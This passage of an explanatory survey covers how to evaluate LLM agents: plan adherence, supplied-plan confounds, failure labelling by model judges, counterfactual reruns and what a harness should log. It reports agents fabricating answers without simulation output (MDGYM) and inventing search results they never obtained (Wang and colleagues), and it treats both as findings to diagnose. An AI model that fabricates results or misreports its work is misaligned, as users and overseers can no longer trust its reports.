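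### Do agents follow their own plans?

An agent can also write a good plan and then not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on household tasks in a text-based world, two sets of web tasks and a set of software problems. The model chose a planning approach and wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of an ordinary agent. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order.

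On three of the four benchmarks, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. The paper's summary gives the range as 22% to 45%, but its detailed results include one model at 12%. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

Compounding explains part of that decline. An agent that follows each step of a plan 80% of the time would pass the check on 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. The check is also noisy. It agreed with two human annotators about as little as they agreed with each other (around 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

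Whether enforcing a plan leads to more successes matters more than whether the agent departs from it, since departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. Oota and colleagues built a separate executor for each planning approach, which forces the run to follow that approach. DeepSeek-V4's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48% to 72% when the matching executor carried out its chosen approach. On one of the web benchmarks, its success rate stayed about the same (47% and 46%).

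DeepSeek-V4 did even better on the household tasks, at 92%, when every task used an approach that tries several plans and keeps the most promising run. Extra attempts explain some of that gain, but the ordinary agent still trailed by 12 to 38 points across the three models when it had three attempts and the same judge to choose among them. On three benchmarks, running the best single approach up to three more times did about as well as picking the best approach for each task with hindsight, so choosing by task showed no clear advantage over extra attempts.

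Rating a plan takes less work than running it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans separately from their execution and suggests that good plans combined with low success point to a problem in execution. This works only if the ratings predict which plans would succeed. In the household tasks, the correlation between a model judge's rating of a plan and the success of the run was at most 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's step-by-step plans scored 2.84 out of 3 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its plans for the several-attempts approach scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Many ratings were close to the maximum, which limits how strong the correlation could be, but running a plan with a reliable executor is still the safer test.

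### What else a supplied plan changes

A supplied plan contains facts as well as an order of steps. If the plan for the acids includes the string for chloroacetic acid, the agent no longer has to find it, and a higher score may have nothing to do with planning. The plan should leave out any values, file names and results that the agent is supposed to find. As a further control, experimenters can give the agent the same facts in random order, without the steps. If success rises as much as it does with the full plan, the facts caused the improvement.

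Added text can also affect an agent regardless of its content. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested this on customer-service tasks by comparing real plans with shuffled text of the same length, made from words in the company's policies. Success was 7.2 percentage points higher with the real plans (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), while adding shuffled text made little difference compared with adding none. This comparison controls for the plan's length but not for leaked knowledge, because the shuffled text contains no facts about the specific task.

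A second objection is that an expert's plan may not suit the agent. In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote plans for 371 questions about tables in scientific papers, but giving models these plans helped only a little. They conclude that models struggle to carry out long calculations even with the right plan, and that following someone else's plan has a *compliance cost*. According to *RunAgent* (2026), GPT-4o planned trips slightly better on its own than when it was given a workable plan to carry out. A system that controlled each step of the same plan did considerably better than either. A low score with a supplied plan can therefore reflect poor execution, an unfamiliar plan or both.

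To measure how much an agent loses by following an expert's plan instead of its own, the tester can start a new run with a plan from one of the agent's successful runs. If the agent does better with that plan than with the expert's, the expert's plan suits it badly. This is possible only for tasks that the agent has solved at least once. Reminders can reduce the problem. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by software agents under eight variations of a plan, and found that repeating the plan periodically kept agents closer to it and could raise their success. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with none, which is a good reason to test every supplied plan with the reliable executor first.

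Finally, a fixed plan removes the need or the chance to replan. A list of twelve calls gives no guidance when a geometry fails to converge. If the expert knows that the quick method fails for formic acid and specifies a slower one, the agent never faces the problem. The expert should write the plan before seeing the results and include branches, such as what to do if an optimisation stops early. The tester can also let the agent change the plan and record every change.

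If the executor is a program that makes all twelve calls before it reports anything, the agent can't revise its plan, so the 45% in the table of four conditions could understate how well the agent plans. The executor can avoid this by returning each result to the agent before the next step, as Jaffe and Sherburn's coding agent does after every experiment.

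## Can the record of a failed run show what went wrong?

Experiments with supplied plans or clean data are expensive, so developers usually start by reading the records of failed runs. They may look for the stage at which the run stopped, the first wrong step, or the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. These can be at different points in the run.

Suppose an agent works through the three acids in a new order, acetic, then chloroacetic, then formic. In call 2 it adds a stray carbon to acetic acid, and in call 6 it does the same to chloroacetic acid. It completes all twelve calls and wrongly names formic acid as the strongest.

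| What the reader looks for | Where it is |
|---|---|
| Stage at which the run stopped | After the final answer, with every calculation finished |
| First wrong step | Call 2 |
| Step whose correction would have saved the run | Call 6 |

Correcting call 2 would not have helped, because propanoic acid is about as weak as acetic acid. A program can use files and logs to find the stage where a run failed, but finding the first wrong step takes a reader who can recognise a wrong string. The last row depends on what would have happened if the run had gone differently, which no record contains.

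### Stages that a program can check

Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *MDGYM*, gave four agents 169 molecular-simulation tasks. The agent had to run a simulation and report quantities such as density to within 5% of a reference value. These are the results for the 57 easy tasks, with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Agent | Tried to run a simulation | Gave an answer | Fully correct |
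|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 19 | 12 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 56 | 21 | 12 |
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder | 13 | 33 | 1 |
| OpenHands with gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 9 | 0 |

Over all 169 tasks, the four agents succeeded 18, 16, 1 and 0 times. These models are now out of date, but the table shows that a developer can learn a lot without interpreting anything. On the easy tasks, Claude Code and Codex nearly always started a simulation, but most of their runs ended without an answer. When they answered, they were right more than half the time. On the hard tasks, they answered about a quarter of the time and were right on only 4% of tasks, so wrong answers were a problem as well as missing ones. Qwen3-Coder gave at least 20 answers without trying to run a simulation.

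Kumar and colleagues also used a language model to read the simulation logs and identify the last stage that each run completed. With GROMACS, one of the two simulation programs, Codex completed the initial set-up in 55 runs but the final stage, which collects the data, in only 15. For Claude Code, the number fell from 70 to 33. Some of these runs may have stopped because of the time limit, which was five minutes plus three times the duration of the reference simulation. An agent that spent most of its time on set-up could run out of time at a later stage without having made a mistake there.

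The reasons for failure are less certain than the stages. A program assigned them by fixed rules, and a run could get more than one:

- *Fabricated answer* means that the agent gave an answer although no simulation output existed or the log contained error lines. This made up 46% of the errors in Qwen3-Coder's failed runs.
- *Premature termination* means that the agent gave no answer although it had time left. This made up 82% of the errors for gpt-oss-20b.
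- *Incorrect post-processing* means that the agent gave a wrong answer after a simulation without errors.

A missing output file is strong evidence that no simulation supports the answer. Error lines are weaker evidence, because an agent that fixes an error and runs the program again may leave the old message in the log. The third rule works by elimination and would mislabel the run in which the agent gave chloroacetic acid an extra carbon. That agent ranked its three numbers correctly, but one of them was for the wrong molecule.

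### Labels from a model judge

*HORIZON*, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, relies on a language model to explain failures. Its developers collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. The judge assigned the 1,995 failures to seven categories:

| Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings changed, or the agent misjudged their state |
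| Instruction | The task was unclear, or the agent missed part of it |
| Planning error | The agent chose a wrong sub-plan or a wrong single action |
| History error accumulation | An early mistake persisted and distorted later work |
| False assumption | The agent treated something unverified as true |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stopped applying an earlier constraint |
| Memory limitation | The agent could no longer hold or retrieve what it needed |

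Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 64.9% of failures for GPT-5-mini and 46.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the category includes single mistakes made while following a sound plan, such as a command with a syntax error. Those are execution failures as defined earlier, so a developer can't use these figures to decide whether to work on planning or execution.

The developers conclude that planning and memory failures make up a growing share of failures as tasks get longer. They break failures down by domain and by model but not by task length, so the evidence for this growth is weak. The differences between models are clearer, with memory limitation accounting for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude's.

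History error accumulation accounted for about one failure in the whole collection. This is hard to reconcile with ChainSWE, where agents fixed far fewer bugs when they started from their own earlier work. The tasks differ, but the labelling may also explain part of the discrepancy. A judge explaining a failure will tend to name the original mistake, so the statistics don't count that mistake's effect on later steps.

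### What agreement between judges means

Two people labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement, measured by *Cohen's kappa*, was 0.61. The model judge's agreement with one human annotator on 40 runs was 0.84. Kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.61 means that the two people agreed on about 77% of the runs, and 0.84 means they agreed on about 90%. With only 40 runs, a kappa of 0.61 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A sample this small also provides almost no information about rare categories.

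The judge agreed with one annotator more closely than the two annotators agreed with each other. Its labels may reflect that annotator's way of using the categories, in which case they would match a second annotator's labels less closely.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that the labels are right. Two readers of the acid run could both spot the stray carbon in call 2, stop reading there and agree that it caused the failure, though it did no harm. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labelling a finished record cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred in the same run. They note that MAST, an earlier set of failure categories, came with a warning that failed verification is also common in successful runs. A simple safeguard is to have the judge label successful runs too, without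 telling it the outcome. If a supposed cause appears equally often in both groups, it probably explains little.

### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues tried to trace failures back to their origin. Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, most of them answering research questions on the web. For each run, it noted the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

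The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabrication, such as a search result the agent never obtained. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of these runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In 32 of the 68, the evidence was already in the record when the agent made the error. In the others, it appeared later, when the agent could still have corrected the error but not avoided it.

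These figures come from one model's reading, which was not checked for agreement with people. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the origin with a step that human experts had blamed. The two were the same step in 40 runs, and the origin was earlier in 37 and later in 11. Some difference is expected, because the experts were looking for the step that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

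The most solid result came from a text search, which needed no judgement. Of the 58 longer records in the same collection, 26 were of runs that ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed the agent that had crashed in 4 of the 25 and a different agent in the other 21. Without a record of what the harness did, a reader can easily mistake a crash for bad reasoning.

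### Naming the decisive step

Those human labels come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built it for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* to test whether models can do this work. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The experts looked for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction turns failure into success. The formal definition also assumes that the agents do everything correctly after the correction. Taken literally, this would make call 2 the decisive error in the acid run, because a run that is correct from call 2 onwards succeeds. If only one call changes and the rest of the run stays the same, the decisive error is call 6. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest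 step after which every possible continuation fails. With calls to spare, the agent could have recounted the atoms at any time before it answered, so the failure step would be the final answer. A benchmark for failure attribution therefore has to state which definition its labels follow.

Models did poorly on Who&When. With the best of three prompting methods, GPT-4o identified the decisive step in 14.2% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. The 14.2% is an average over the two parts of the collection and over tests with and without the correct answer. On records of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the decisive step was close to zero. The models were better at identifying the responsible agent (53.5% with the best method for that), and over the whole set of longer records they correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer can therefore use such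 labels to decide which component to examine first, but not to explain a particular run.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model for this task. It named the right step in 20.7% of the 58 longer Who&When records, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 17.2% to 19.0%, or one or two fewer records. On the shorter records, the small model scored 42.9% when it had the correct answer and 37.3% when it didn't, while Claude scored 40.7% and 38.8%. These models are old, and current ones may do better. But Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, found that the internal states of a language model reading the record only weakly separate root-cause steps from other steps.

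High scores for identifying the decisive step in a failed run also need checking. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always choosing the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. On failures where a rerun can confirm the decisive step, the same strategy does little better than chance.

### Correcting the blamed step and rerunning

A label becomes a testable claim if the tester can return to the blamed step:

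1. Restore the files, the programs and the text that the agent had seen, as they were just before the step.
2. Replace the blamed action with a correct one that gives no hint about later steps.
3. Let the same agent continue, several times.
4. Continue the same number of times with the original action left in place.

If runs succeed much more often after a step is corrected, that step mattered. Correcting a harmless step is a useful extra control, because any interruption might make an agent more careful.

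The uncorrected continuations matter because agents sometimes succeed by luck. To produce training data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues went through each failed run from the beginning, using a model to correct one step at a time and then rerunning the rest. They blamed the first step whose correction led to success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of reruns from any early step, with or without a correction. A search that tries each step once would then stop at one of the first five steps 83% of the time, even if all five were harmless. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) avoids this by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts, although Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its author validated it only on two synthetic examples.

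A step may have contributed to the failure even if correcting it doesn't save the run. If the agent had miscopied chloroacetic acid and also planned to pick the highest free energy, correcting only one of these errors would not save the run. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs.

Restoring an earlier state means restoring more than the conversation. If the tester corrects the string in the conversation but leaves the faulty geometry file on disk, the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a subtler problem. They replaced the model with a fixed program, used tools that failed at random, and saved 24 intermediate states. They then compared each restored run with the original. At a failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20%, 20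 did. The snapshots lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the fault. Once the snapshots included the position, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

The amount of work depends on how many steps the tester checks. Correcting each call of a 12-call run in turn, with ten continuations each, takes 660 further calls, and doing the same for a 50-call run takes 12,250. Testing only the blamed step takes far fewer calls. Ten continuations with the correction and ten without are plenty if success rises from 10% to 90%, but a rise from 30% to 60% needs about 40 of each. In the protein-binding task, every continuation from a step before the main simulation would take another 20 hours of computing, and there may be no sample left to repeat a physical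 experiment.

A practical compromise is to have a model label all the failures, and then to rerun a random sample of them with the labelled error corrected. If the reruns confirm 30 of 50 sampled labels, readers know roughly how much to trust the rest. Few researchers have done even this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

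### What to log

Most of these checks are impossible if the harness saves only the conversation. A minimum log would contain the following:

| Event | What to save | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|---|
| Model request | The exact text the model received, its output, version and settings | Whether the agent had the contrary evidence when it acted |
| Tool call | Arguments, full result, errors, start and end times, program version | Whether a value changed between one call and the next |
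| File change | The call that made it and a fingerprint of the new contents | Which later results used a faulty file |
| Plan or revision | The text, whenever the agent writes one | Whether the agent departed from its plan |
| Harness action | Retries, deleted history, timeouts, provider errors, substituted answers | Whether the agent or the harness ended the run |
| Saved state | Files, running programs and random-number positions at each milestone | Whether correcting a step changes the outcome |
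| Final answer | The file behind each number and the grader's verdict | Whether a completed calculation supports the answer |

In the acid run, this log would contain ClCC(=O)O in the result of call 5 and ClCCC(=O)O in the arguments of call 6. A short program could flag the mismatch without a judge.

Saved states take up the most space. Where calls are quick, the harness can save fewer states and rebuild the rest by repeating the recorded calls. This reproduced all 24 states in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test when they also fixed the random numbers. Hosted models often can't repeat their output exactly, so the rebuild should use the recorded calls instead of asking the model for new ones. Before correcting anything, the tester should replay the rest of the original run from the restored state and confirm that the tools return the same results.
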